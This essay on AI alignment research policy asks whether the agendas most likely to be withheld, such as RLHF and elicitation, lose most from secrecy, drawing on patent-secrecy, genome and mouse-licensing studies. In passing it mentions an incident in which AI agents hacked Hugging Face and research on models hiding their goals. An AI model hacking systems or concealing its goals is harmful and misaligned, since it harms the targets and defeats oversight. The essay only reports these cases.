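# Do the alignment research areas most likely to be withheld lose most from secrecy?

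## What spillover, exposure and loss mean, and why their overlap matters

AI alignment is the technical problem of getting highly capable AI systems to behave in ways that stay acceptable to people, even under attack or in untested conditions. AI safety is the wider effort to prevent harm from AI, which also includes company procedures and technical standards. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, distinguishes the two in roughly this way. Researchers work on alignment at universities, nonprofits, government institutes, and the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

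Most alignment researchers work within an agenda, meaning a line of alignment research with its own methods and aims. Some agendas produce results that also make AI systems more capable. A company may not want competitors to read such a result, and a government may not want a rival state to read it, so both have a motive to restrict publication. Restriction is a loss for safety, because other researchers can't build on work they haven't seen. Is that loss greatest in the agendas where restriction is most likely?

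Three agendas supply most of the examples.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the first model so that the second scores its outputs highly. This lets developers train a model on preferences that nobody could write down as rules, and makes the model easier to sell.

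Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. A model might pass every test for reasons its developers would dislike, and examining those computations is one of the few ways to find out. The same understanding could also help developers make the model work better.

Elicitation means getting a model to show the full ability it already has. Methods include better prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training) and a harness, the software that manages a model's context, tools and repeated attempts during a task. Safety evaluators need elicitation because a test that misses a dangerous ability makes a model look safer than it is, and developers need it because customers pay for ability.

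### Spillover

Capabilities spillover is the gain in AI systems' general abilities, efficiency or commercial usefulness that results from safety research. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call much the same thing "capabilities externalities". They imagine a researcher who wants to improve a model's score on a safety metric. One method raises the score without making the model more able in other ways. Another also makes the model more accurate and better at reasoning across ordinary tasks, and that additional gain is the externality.

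Their example of truthfulness shows how easily this happens by accident. A researcher can make a model more truthful by making it more honest, by improving its calibration (how well its confidence matches how often it is right), or by making it more accurate. Greater accuracy is a gain in general capability, even if the researcher didn't intend one.

Spillover is harder to measure than to define. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models on safety benchmarks and on general capabilities, and found that many of the safety scores rose and fell with capability. This is a reason to be wary of the benchmarks, but it doesn't show how much capability any particular safety technique adds, since a correlation across existing models could arise without the technique contributing anything.

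The literature often uses "dual-use" to mean spillover, which is confusing because the term has another meaning. In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, Charlie Steiner points out that outside alignment it describes things like nuclear technology, which can produce electricity or bombs, while people in alignment often use it for any technique that advances both alignment and capabilities. Instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards are dual-use in the first sense, but a competitor could learn very little from them about building a stronger model.

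### Exposure

Exposure is how likely a publication restriction is to lead someone to withhold, delay or redact an agenda's results. Spillover raises exposure, but so do many other things. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* lists reasons a laboratory might keep safety work internal. Writing a good paper takes time, and much engineering work doesn't feel novel enough to write up. The laboratory may also have commercial reasons, such as wanting to be known as the only safe company or not wanting to advertise a problem it hasn't solved. It may even worry that papers about misbehaving AI will end up in the training data of later models and lead those models to misbehave.

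A rule that targets a field doesn't by itself show that the field has become more closed. Outside alignment, *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that international co-authorship did not fall most steeply in the fields that US research-security policy targeted most explicitly. In China, the share of work that was internationally co-authored rose in computer science and materials science between 2008 and 2022, while the declines in dentistry and psychology were among the steepest. The parallel is loose because co-authorship is different from publication, but it is a reason to estimate exposure from what happens to results rather than from the list of topics that officials worry about.

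### Loss from withholding

Loss from withholding is the safety progress a research agenda fails to make because its results are shared only inside one organisation or with chosen recipients, rather than published. The loss depends heavily on independent rediscovery, which is when another group reaches the same result without access to the withheld work. If a second group finds the method three months later and publishes it, the field has lost about three months of work with it. If nobody finds it, the loss keeps growing.

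These three quantities can come apart in every direction.

RLHF had a great deal of spillover and, in its early years, little exposure. Its developers published it, and companies then built profitable chatbots with it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how far language models help people with little biology training, is an example of exposure without spillover. The published paper gives aggregate results and omits operational detail. The concern was that this detail could help someone cause harm, not that it would improve a language model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) also treats the two concerns separately. It gives RLHF as an example of safety research that improves performance, and describes evaluations of a model's chemical, biological, radiological and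 nuclear capabilities as sensitive because they involve national-security information.

The biology study also shows that exposure can come with a fairly small loss. A regulator who needs to know that novices can now match or outperform experts on some tasks can learn it from the aggregate results, although someone who wants to repeat the experiment loses more.

A large loss can also occur where there is no spillover. Suppose a laboratory's researchers find that its model is less safe than a competitor's, and the laboratory shelves the paper. No competitor could have used the finding to build a stronger model, but customers and safety researchers would have wanted it badly. This is plausible, since former researchers told the Financial Times in 2025 that Google DeepMind had grown wary of papers that might reflect poorly on its Gemini models, an account that *On closed-door AI safety research*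 recounts.

### The forms a restriction takes

Restrictions differ a good deal in how much they hold back.

- Refusal to publish. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Under the policy, which *I Would Have Solved Alignment* quotes, results stay internal unless there is an explicit decision to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit. OpenAI's charter already expected that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018).
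- Embargo. The holder publishes later. Computer-security researchers do this routinely when they tell a software developer about a flaw and wait for a repair before announcing it, and Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) describes proposals to treat other risky computer science in the same way. Navaie would have researchers announce at once that they are holding something back, with the reason, and release the thing itself when the risk has fallen.
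- Redaction. The holder publishes with parts missing. OpenAI redacted non-public information from a report by two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, on a 2026 incident in which agents running on its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* recounts.
- Sharing with chosen recipients. A laboratory might give model weights or evaluation records to vetted outsiders who agree to terms. Companies also share among themselves: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement in March 2025, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances. Its public description doesn't appear to cover alignment techniques.
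- Legal control. Governments keep lists of goods and software that need permission to cross borders, and Bucknall and colleagues note that academics working with partners in rival states may have to consult the US Commerce Control List. Contracts can do similar work. Reuters saw one that can stop an outside evaluator from publishing a laboratory's confidential information without its consent.

These overlap in practice. A laboratory can share a result with three outside groups under contract, publish a redacted version a year later, and never release the rest.

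### Why the overlap matters

Give each agenda an exposure *e*, a probability between 0 and 1, and a loss *L*, the safety progress forgone if its results stay private. The expected loss across *n* agendas is the sum of the products:

expected loss = *e*₁*L*₁ + *e*₂*L*₂ + … + *e*ₙ*L*ₙ

This example uses invented numbers for three agendas, whose exposures are the same in both cases. In the first case, the most exposed agenda has the most to lose. The second case assigns the same losses in reverse order, so that agenda has the least to lose.

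| Agenda | Exposure | Loss, first case | Exposure × loss | Loss, reversed | Exposure × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 16 | 12.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 10 | 5.0 | 10 | 5.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 16 | 3.2 |
| Total | | 30 | 18.6 | 30 | 11.4 |

Average exposure is 0.5 in both cases and average loss is 10. Somebody who knew only the averages would multiply them, count three agendas and arrive at 15, which is 3.6 too low in the first case and 3.6 too high in the other. The gap comes from the covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to be high together:

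expected loss = *n* × (average exposure × average loss + covariance of exposure and loss)

Here the covariance is 1.2 in the first case and −1.2 in the other, and three times 1.2 is 3.6.

The pattern also affects which agenda a government should exempt from its restrictions if it could exempt only one. In the first case, exempting A removes 12.8 of the 18.6 in loss, more than two thirds. In the reversed case it removes 3.2 of 11.4, and exempting B would do more good.

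No real figures of this kind exist. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* tries something similar for a single publication, using ratios such as the number of researchers who would apply it to alignment divided by the number who would apply it to capabilities. It concedes that hard numbers are "essentially impossible to conjure". But we can hope to learn the sign of the covariance, which needs only a rough ordering of agendas by exposure and by loss.

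The sum also treats withholding as all or nothing, though a six-month embargo or a light redaction would forgo only part of *L*. It adds up the agendas as if they were independent, but a gap in one may make results in another harder to use. It also counts only the losses from restriction, while secrecy slows general AI progress too, which some people would welcome. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said commercial pressure meant that some research could no longer circulate as openly. He called this a shame, but he also thought that slower progress in AI "may be a good thing". A full case for or against a restriction would have to weigh that benefit against the expected loss.

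### Who bears the loss

The *L* in the formula has no value until somebody says whose loss it is.

A laboratory that withholds a result can still use it, but it loses outside criticism and the improvements that others would have made. It is hard to say how much that criticism is worth at present. Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external adversarial test of its central claim. Taken at face value, this suggests that laboratories that publish get less checking than one might suppose. But the sample is small, one person coded it, and a paper usually can't cite a replication that came after it.

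Rival laboratories lose the use of a withheld method. They may release models that it would have made safer, or pay a second team to work it out. Word of mouth sometimes makes this loss smaller than it looks. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff says in *On closed-door AI safety research* that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which may help laboratories located close together.

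Such gossip is less likely to reach a university group on another continent. When outside researchers choose their projects, they have to guess what the laboratories are doing. Sometimes they guess wrong and repeat finished work, or all avoid an obvious topic because they assume a laboratory is already working on it.

The ranking of research areas can therefore depend on whose loss is counted. A better way of training on human feedback is worth most to organisations that train large models, so rival laboratories probably lose more than outside evaluators when it is withheld. Evaluators probably lose more when an elicitation harness is kept private, because rivals have engineers to build their own, while an evaluator with a weaker harness may underestimate what a model can do. Training methods could therefore rank first for rivals and elicitation first for evaluators, even though the same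 work is withheld from both.

### Three views

Few authors have ranked agendas by what secrecy costs them, so the positions below come largely from arguments that people made for other purposes.

One view is that the most exposed research loses least from secrecy, because results with commercial value attract many groups, and one of them will soon rediscover what another hides. The opposite view is that it loses most, because other safety researchers most need to use and check the results that improve working systems. A third view is that agendas are the wrong thing to rank, because the loss depends on which part of a result a group withholds.

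## The view that the most exposed research loses least from secrecy

According to this view, safety research loses little when a laboratory keeps secret a training method that makes its model both safer and easier to sell. The laboratory will keep funding the method because it makes money, and customers will get the safer model even if the method is unpublished. Competitors want the same improvement, so several are probably working on it already, and one will find something similar within months. Staff who change employers or talk to friends at other companies may spread the method sooner.

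If a laboratory withholds a result that does nothing for its products, such as a theoretical account of when a model would hide its goals, no competitor has a commercial reason to look for it. The few researchers who care may be busy with other things, and years could pass before anyone repeats the work. Laboratories most want to hide results that improve their products, so the research most likely to be withheld would lose least from secrecy.

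Parts of this argument come from a debate about whether safety researchers should do work that speeds up AI. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, claimed that other people would have developed it anyway. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) quotes this claim and rejects it. Nate Soares of MIRI, in *A note about differential technological development*, says that mainstream research is less likely to make a large difference, because somebody else would probably have the same idea a few months or years later. Both men were discussing how much harm research does by speeding up AI, but hiding a result also sets safety back less if others would soon have found it.

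The argument is easier to test as a product:

loss from withholding = *s* × *T*

Here *s* is the safety progress per month that other people would make with the result, and *T* is the number of months until they get it some other way. In an invented example, a method that improves products has an *s* of 4 and a *T* of 3, so its loss is 12, while a safety-only result has an *s* of 1 and a *T* of 36, so its loss is 36. The method is four times as useful to safety but loses a third as much. If rediscovering it took twelve months instead of three, its loss would be 48, which is more than the safety-only result loses. In general, exposed work that is *n* times as useful to safety loses less only if it resurfaces more than *n* times as fast.

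### How long rediscovery takes

One anecdote suggests that *T* can be long even for a simple and valuable method. Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, an AI safety company, the method was known for a few years to a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that runs on a language model, before it became widely known. Laboratories then began training models to do it. They seem to have missed or ignored it until then, although it needed no special equipment. However, Conjecture points out that few researchers worked at the cutting edge at the time and that companies felt little market pressure before ChatGPT. The same gap would probably close faster today.

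A more systematic test is whether companies that use the same amount of computing power for training get equally good models, as they roughly should if useful methods spread quickly. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They separated the effect of training compute from progress shared by all developers and from advantages specific to one company. Company-specific advantages explained 14–18% of the differences in performance. Among smaller models, some developers got the same score with up to 61 times less compute than others. They conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

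This is evidence against rediscovery within months, though weaker than the figure of 61 suggests. A company's advantage includes good data and skilled engineers as well as secret methods, and a competitor doesn't gain the data or engineers by having the same idea. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance, so secrets seem to have mattered least for the strongest models. In the full sample, the estimated advantages of OpenAI and Anthropic over small developers are also too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which do extra computation before answering, because they lacked data on how much computation these models used.

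Slow diffusion might still let everyone catch up eventually. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) presents a model in which weaker developers gain on the leaders even if the leaders keep some innovations private, provided that shared progress doesn't stop altogether. But this result is about the long run, so it doesn't much help a safety team that needs a method before next year's models arrive.

The best evidence on what happens when an authority hides useful work comes from patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret on national-security grounds, with up to two years in prison for disobeying. In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) examined whether such orders held back other inventors by studying patents from 1982 to 2000 that had been subject to them.

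Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so they looked at the older patents that the secret ones had built on. They matched these with patents of the same class and year that had received exactly as many citations up to then, but whose successors were published normally, and counted how many later patents cited each group. Where secrecy lasted at least three years, the patents behind secret inventions received about 1.35 fewer citations during that time, a drop of 41% relative to the average of 3.31. The drop was 45% when they counted up to five years after the secrecy ended, so citations after publication had not made up for the loss. Secrecy orders that lasted less than a year had no detectable effect. They caused no real delay, because patents took longer than that to appear anyway.

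By the same calculation, citations from firms without Defense Department research contracts fell by about 72%, compared with about 27% for citations from contractors, who may have had other ways of hearing about the work.

A secrecy order restricts more than a laboratory's decision not to publish, because it also stops the informal talk that the rediscovery argument partly relies on. Many of the patents concerned radar or explosives, where fewer groups probably competed than do in AI. A missing citation might also mean that an inventor kept a new invention quiet, but citations fell among non-contractors too, who had less reason to do so, which suggests that people did invent less. De Rassenfosse and colleagues didn't compare inventions of high and low commercial value, so their results can't be used to rank research areas by how much they lose from secrecy, but they do make it hard to assume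 that others will rediscover a sensitive and useful result.

*The Securitization of Science*, by Caroline Wagner, reports that after 2018 the internationally co-authored share of Chinese research fell by only 3–6 percentage points in the fields closest to military use, against 8–24 points in fields such as psychology and nursing. Wagner's explanation is that researchers keep the partnerships that are worth the extra trouble and drop the marginal ones. If alignment worked the same way, the results people most wanted would tend to be shared despite secrecy.

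I wouldn't lean on this pattern much.

 

A share also falls when purely domestic research grows faster, and Wagner thinks this explains most of the decline in the health fields. Co-authorship is also a poor proxy for loss, because partnerships that never formed and classified work leave no papers to count. Two people can also keep writing together but leave out the sensitive part. Wagner found hints of this in a preliminary sample of computer-science titles and abstracts. Between 2014–2017 and 2019–2023, the word "jamming" became about half as common in papers with a Chinese affiliation, while becoming nearly five times as common worldwide. She couldn't tell whether the research had changed or only the wording, and a count of co-authored papers wouldn't show which.

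### What a commercial sponsor pays for

The claim about sponsors has better support. Conjecture lists venture capital, prestige, publicity around model releases and benchmark records among the rewards for advancing capabilities, and judges them much stronger than the rewards for alignment. A withheld method with commercial value will probably keep its funding.

But a company can use a method every day without knowing whether it makes the model safe. Suppose a training method reduces complaints about harmful answers. The drop in complaints justifies the expense to managers, who then have less reason to pay someone to check whether the model gives fewer harmful answers or only fewer that users notice. A competitor who rediscovers the method has the same incentives, so its use of the method adds little reassurance.

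That competitor may also keep the method secret. If five laboratories each found it and none published it, *T* would be a few months for the laboratories, while a university group might wait indefinitely.

### Quick rediscovery makes secrecy less useful too

If another group rediscovers a withheld result and publishes it within three months, safety researchers lose at most three months' use of it, but secrecy also holds competitors back by no more than that.

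Suppose others would rediscover a withheld result after *T* months, and that publishing it would add *s* of safety progress and *c* of competitors' capability progress in each of those months. Withholding it then prevents *c* × *T* of capability progress and *s* × *T* of safety progress. A shorter *T* shrinks both by the same proportion, so quick rediscovery lowers the stakes but can't make withholding worthwhile if it wasn't already. Some burdens of restriction, such as the time staff spend reviewing papers and negotiating contracts, don't shrink with *T*, and if *T* is short enough they will outweigh any benefit of the delay. A defender of restriction can't claim both that safety loses little because others will soon find the result and that secrecy will hold rivals back for years.

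Conjecture objects when researchers use the same reasoning to argue that advancing capabilities is harmless if others would soon do the same work. It argues that what seems obvious to one researcher often isn't obvious to others, that a small early step can have large effects later because progress compounds, and that the small accelerations would add up if every alignment researcher reasoned this way.

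Compounding growth in capability doesn't increase the time saved by a one-time improvement. Suppose capability doubles every year and a new method makes models 10% better once. Every later milestone then arrives about 50 days sooner, whether the method came early or late, even though the absolute gap between capability with and without the method keeps widening. If somebody else would have found the method three months later, the gap closes at that point, and milestones after it arrive when they would have anyway.

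Early publication has a lasting effect only if it speeds up other work, perhaps by attracting investment. If it made progress 20% faster during those three months, later milestones would arrive about 18 days sooner. Two dozen publications with the same effect could together bring them forward by more than a year. Conjecture worries about this kind of cumulative effect if everyone treats the effect of their own publication as negligible.

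### Soares's argument for accepting the loss

Whether a year matters depends on what alignment researchers still have to do. Soares argues that some alignment work has to happen in sequence and that extra people can't speed it up. He therefore rejects a common defence of research with spillover, that it is good on balance because it advances alignment more than capabilities.

His toy model assumes that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people working in parallel would finish them in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that take 25 years each. Four people could finish these in 25 years, and adding more people would not speed them up.

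Suppose AGI is 26 years away, so the four long pieces can finish with a year to spare. Now suppose somebody publishes research that completes all 900 parallel person-years but brings AGI forward by two years. The long pieces would then finish a year too late, which is fatal in the model even though all the parallel work is done.

Soares places work that relies on observing current systems towards the parallel end, where adding researchers speeds up progress, and theoretical work on minds and optimisation towards the serial end, where progress depends more on time. By that standard, much of RLHF and elicitation research looks parallel. If keeping it secret delays AGI, more researchers could later make up the lost safety progress, but they could not recover the years lost if AGI came sooner. This is a reason to accept the loss of safety progress even if it turns out to be large.

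But it is hard to reconcile with the rediscovery argument. Secrecy saves a lot of serial time only if competitors take a long time to find the result, in which case safety researchers may wait a long time for it too. Someone who believes that rediscovery takes three months can't expect secrecy about one method to save two years.

The toy model's result also depends on when AGI arrives. If AGI is 40 years away, losing two years makes no difference, and if it is 20 years away, the long pieces fail anyway. The loss matters only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. Somebody who thought every date from 10 to 50 years away equally likely would give that a 5% chance. Five percentage points is a large loss, but 900 person-years of alignment research could outweigh it if researchers would otherwise probably not finish that work in time. Soares says that his real picture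 is more complex than the toy model. One reader who replied to him asked for numbers, and suspected that other effects of research, such as those on the attitudes of future AI developers, often matter more than its effect on timelines.

Another reader asked whether building AGI also has serial parts. If it does, alignment work that speeds up only the parallel parts of capabilities research wouldn't bring AGI much closer. The reader guessed that Soares would see little serial work left in capabilities research. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives some reason to think otherwise. It argues that adding researchers, even automated ones, can't speed up AI research without limit, partly because experiments and training runs have "serial depth".

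Other replies question how much serial work alignment needs. One points out that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, while engineering often goes faster when many people join in, as it has in wartime. The response was that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem. Another reply suggests that people might get by with a "craft" of alignment, meaning methods that work on current systems without a full theory, and then use those systems to help align stronger ones. Researchers would then depend heavily on practical methods for training and testing models, the methods companies have most reason to keep secret.

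## The view that the most exposed research loses most from secrecy

A method that improves a product usually has to work on real models and many tasks at an affordable price. Researchers want much the same from a method before they build on it. According to this view, the same qualities therefore make a method valuable both for products and to other safety researchers, so a laboratory that hides its most profitable results also hides the ones most useful to others.

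By contrast, theoretical work, such as an account of when a model would hide its goals, might matter enormously one day, but few people can do much with it until somebody turns it into a test or a training method. After that, more researchers can use it, and companies have more reason to keep it to themselves.

The rediscovery argument relies on exposed results having a short *T*. The opposing claim is that their *s* is so much larger that their loss, *s* × *T*, is still greater.

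Several things could make *s* large. Researchers can reuse parts of a method in later ones, as work on debate and reward modelling did with RLHF. Outsiders can look for faults that the owner has little reason to seek. A laboratory that finds a serious flaw in its main training method may have to delay a release or explain itself to customers, while a doctoral student who finds the same flaw benefits by publishing it. Other laboratories can also use the method to train models that they would otherwise release without it.

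Commercial value and value to other researchers only tend to share a source, though. A training method that needs thousands of paid raters could be worth a lot of money to a company and be nearly useless to a university that can't pay them. A collection of models with deliberately planted flaws could help hundreds of researchers practise finding them without improving anyone's product.

### Adoption and follow-on research

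Secrecy costs safety in two ways that can last for different lengths of time. Adoption is lost when other companies release models without the method. Follow-on research is lost when nobody outside the owner improves the method or checks it. The product can be split accordingly:

loss from withholding = *a* × *T*ₐ + *f* × *T*ᶠ

Here *a* is the monthly safety progress from other companies using the method, and *T*ₐ is the number of months until they have it. *f* is the monthly safety progress from outside research on the method, and *T*ᶠ is the number of months until outside researchers can read about it.

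In the earlier invented example, a commercial method had an *s* of 4 and a *T* of 3, so its loss was 12, compared with 36 for a safety-only result. Suppose half of the method's value comes from adoption and half from follow-on research. Suppose also that competitors still find it after three months but tell nobody, and outside researchers wait 24 months. The method's loss is then 2 × 3 + 2 × 24 = 54, which is more than the safety-only result's 36.

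Those numbers aren't evidence about the real world. Economists have measured losses in other sciences where an authority or a company restricted some results while similar ones stayed open. None of the studies below concerns alignment, and they support this view only if the losses from restriction were larger where the knowledge was more widely useful.

If secrecy prevents the same percentage of later papers for every result, the most widely useful results lose the most. Suppose one result would lead to 40 later papers and another to 4. If secrecy prevents a quarter of each, the first result loses ten papers and the second loses one. But if people find ways around the secrecy when they badly want a result, the first might lose only 2% of its later papers, or 0.8 of a paper, which is less than the one paper the second loses.

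### Secret patents in the Second World War

The secrecy orders that de Rassenfosse and colleagues studied followed a much larger program in the Second World War. The US patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, covering subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, and lifted nearly all the orders at once in November 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, identified 8,475 of these applications in government records. By 1979, 6,353 of them had become patents, which he could compare with other patents.

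One official who reviewed applications said he asked whether an invention had a direct bearing on the war effort and whether the enemy could use it. He didn't mention its value to other inventors. Even so, the patents under secrecy orders later received more than one and a half times as many citations as the typical patent of the same class and year. This supports the idea of a shared source, since the inventions that officials most wanted to hide were also ones that other people built on. Officials hid them for military reasons, but Gross notes that most of the heavily affected technologies also had commercial value.

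Measuring the cost of secrecy was harder, because important inventions attract citations whether or not they have been secret. The secrecy orders ended together, so patents filed earlier had stayed secret for longer, and Gross made use of this. A secret patent filed in 1940 took about two and a half years longer to appear than other patents of its class and year, while one filed in 1945 had no detectable delay. He compared secret patents with open ones from the same class and year, and checked whether the secret ones did worse when they had been filed earlier.

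Among inventors without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely than those from 1940 to receive at least one citation, relative to open patents of the same age. About 86% of all patents in this group were cited at least once. Patents that officials had reviewed but left open showed no such pattern, which makes it less likely that the review process itself explains the difference. Gross found no detectable loss among contractors, who could ask permission to share inventions with military suppliers.

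Two details fit the claim about outsiders. The loss was in citations by other parties, not in inventors' citations of their own earlier patents. It was also concentrated in patents filed three or four years later and then faded. Gross takes this to mean that a generation of follow-on inventions went missing, not that people forgot the secret inventions for good.

The study doesn't show that more useful inventions lost more from secrecy. Gross didn't sort inventions by usefulness in advance, and the nearest evidence leans the other way. Longer secrecy lowered a patent's chance of receiving one or two citations, but he detected no effect on its chance of receiving many. If the most widely useful inventions had lost most, we would expect an effect there too. Perhaps people who needed an important invention found another way to get it, or perhaps the estimates are too noisy to tell.

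Adoption seems to have recovered fairly quickly at Du Pont, the one company where Gross could look for it. He searched the chemical company's product catalogues for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in patent titles between 1940 and 1945. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there. Almost none of the terms from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups. Customers may not have gone without in the meantime, since another company could have sold a substitute under a different name.

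Secrecy also seems to have driven some inventors out of the affected fields. Gross's estimates imply that, among companies without research contracts, one with secrecy orders on half of its wartime patent applications in a field became about 20 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than one with orders on hardly any. If companies had only switched from patents to trade secrets, Gross thinks large ones would have reacted most, but small ones did. An alignment researcher who can't publish on one topic might similarly move to another, and a count of delayed papers would not include that loss.

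However, the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. Gross suggests that secrecy's effect on total invention may have been limited, though he had no clean comparison group for whole fields.

### Genes that one company sequenced first

Two groups raced to sequence the human genome around 2000. The publicly funded Human Genome Project put each sequence online within a day. Celera, a private company, let people look at its draft in 2001 but forbade them to redistribute it, and anyone who wanted to make a product had to negotiate a licence. The restriction on each gene ended when the public project sequenced that gene, and by 2003 the project had sequenced all of Celera's genes.

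*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) compares 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced at first with 2,851 others that became available in the same year. By 2009 the Celera genes averaged 1.2 scientific publications each, compared with 2.1 for the others. Companies and hospitals offered diagnostic tests using 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

Part of that gap exists because the public project had targeted genes of known medical importance, which left Celera with less promising genes on average. To account for this, Williams compared each gene before and after the restriction ended, and compared Celera genes that the public project reached in 2002 with those it reached in 2003. Earlier publication counts didn't predict in which of those years a gene was reached, so the two groups should have been about equally promising. Overall, she estimates that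 the restriction reduced later research and product development by roughly 20–30%.

The comparison between 2002 and 2003 also shows that the harm lasted for years. Scientists soon published on the 2002 and 2003 genes at similar rates, but in 2008 they still knew less about what the 2003 genes did. Williams couldn't rule out that the extra year of restriction had permanently set research back by a full year.

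This is strong evidence that even a short restriction causes some loss, but Williams didn't report whether the loss was larger for the more promising genes. The restricted genes were the less promising ones, which doesn't match the pattern of exposure this view describes. Williams points out that the loss could be substantial if the more valuable technologies were also more likely to be restricted. That is close to the claim about alignment, but she didn't test it.

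Her data do support the idea of a shared source. About 70% of the genes that had a diagnostic test by 2009 had been the subject of more than ten publications before 2001, compared with almost none of the genes without a test. Some of this link is unavoidable, since nobody can sell a test for a disease until researchers have connected a gene to it. But the same is often true of training methods, which companies can sell only after researchers have made them work.

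Researchers may have moved from Celera's genes to others, in which case the restricted genes lost more than genetics as a whole did. Science lost the difference in value between the projects researchers would have chosen and the ones they did. An alignment researcher who can't study a laboratory's training method will probably also study something else. If the shared source is real, the replacement will tend to be less useful.

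Private licences or private sharing among laboratories might have prevented the loss. Several drug companies paid for early access to Celera's data, reportedly $5–15 million a year, although they knew it would soon be free. Craig Venter, who led Celera, said, "They didn't want to wait for it."

Williams suggests why such deals didn't reach everyone. A company seeking a licence for a new diagnostic test had to tell its idea to Celera, which also developed tests and could copy it. Academics didn't need a licence for non-commercial work, but some were unsure what the terms allowed, including one scientist who wondered whether she could share the data with her graduate students. Someone who suspects a fault in a laboratory's private method faces a similar problem, because asking for access may mean explaining the suspicion to the people it would embarrass.

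Celera also couldn't make up the loss by doing all the follow-on work itself, because its scientists didn't know every use others might find for the genes. The same limit applies to a laboratory with a very good safety team.

### Mice that academics could use more freely

DuPont held rights to Cre-lox, a tool for engineering mice that researchers used to study what a gene does in a particular organ, and to OncoMouse, a mouse engineered to develop cancer. In the late 1990s, the company reached agreements with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that made both easier for academics to use. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) used those agreements to measure how openness affected later research.

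They compared papers on the affected mice with papers on other engineered mice, before and after the agreements. Knock-out mice, in which researchers have disabled a chosen gene, made a good comparison. Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues (2010) explain in *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* that the knock-out and Cre-lox technologies were both published and patented, but nobody enforced the knock-out patent against academics, while DuPont significantly limited academics' use of Cre-lox.

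According to Williams, an early version of the study found that citations to papers on the affected mice rose by 20–40% relative to papers on unaffected mice. Murray and colleagues also found that more new researchers entered the field and that work went in more varied directions. Papers that cite an article normally introduce fewer new keywords as the article ages, but a summary by the American Economic Association describes a burst of new keywords around the Cre-lox and OncoMouse articles once access improved.

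That variety matters for the argument about faults because an owner can fund more work on questions it already has, but is less likely to fund work on questions it hasn't thought of or would prefer not to ask. New keywords show that a wider group of people were asking different questions about the mice, but not that anybody found a fault in them.

Scientists evidently wanted these mice, since NIH's *Joint Recommendations* record that advisory groups had asked for a solution to DuPont's restrictions on both technologies. The estimate of 20–40% therefore concerns tools in high demand, which makes it hard to argue that people always find a way around a restriction when they care enough. But without a similar estimate for restricted mice that few people wanted, nobody can tell whether the popular ones lost more.

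The agreements didn't reduce the creation of new engineered mice, which is evidence against a common argument for restriction, that inventors will stop inventing if others can use their work. This evidence is weaker for AI companies, because academics benefit when other people build on their work, whereas a company might spend less on a safety method that its competitors could copy. The OncoMouse agreement partly avoided this problem. According to NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement*, it opened the technology to research while protecting DuPont's income from commercial uses. An AI company would find that harder to arrange for a training method, because a competitor can use a published idea without anybody noticing.

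### How many other people were looking

Someone who expects quick rediscovery can accept all these findings and still doubt that they apply to machine learning, where many groups train similar models on similar hardware and can often test an idea within days. Fewer groups were probably working on the same problem in wartime radar or mouse genetics. By 1943, US patent applications had fallen by nearly half as resources went to the war.

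The difference between patents and secrecy is a good reason not to apply the mouse estimate here. A patent holder can restrict even people who reach the same invention independently, so quick rediscovery wouldn't have made the mice freely available. A laboratory that only keeps a method secret can't stop a competitor who finds it from using it.

Celera's genes are a better test, because another group was certain to sequence them and everyone knew roughly when. Research on them still suffered, but the wait was only one or two years, and Williams's results suggest that they lost about as much research time as the delay lasted. If another group publishes a withheld alignment method after three months, the same relationship implies that about three months of follow-on research is lost. A widely useful method could then easily lose less research than an obscure one that stays hidden for years.

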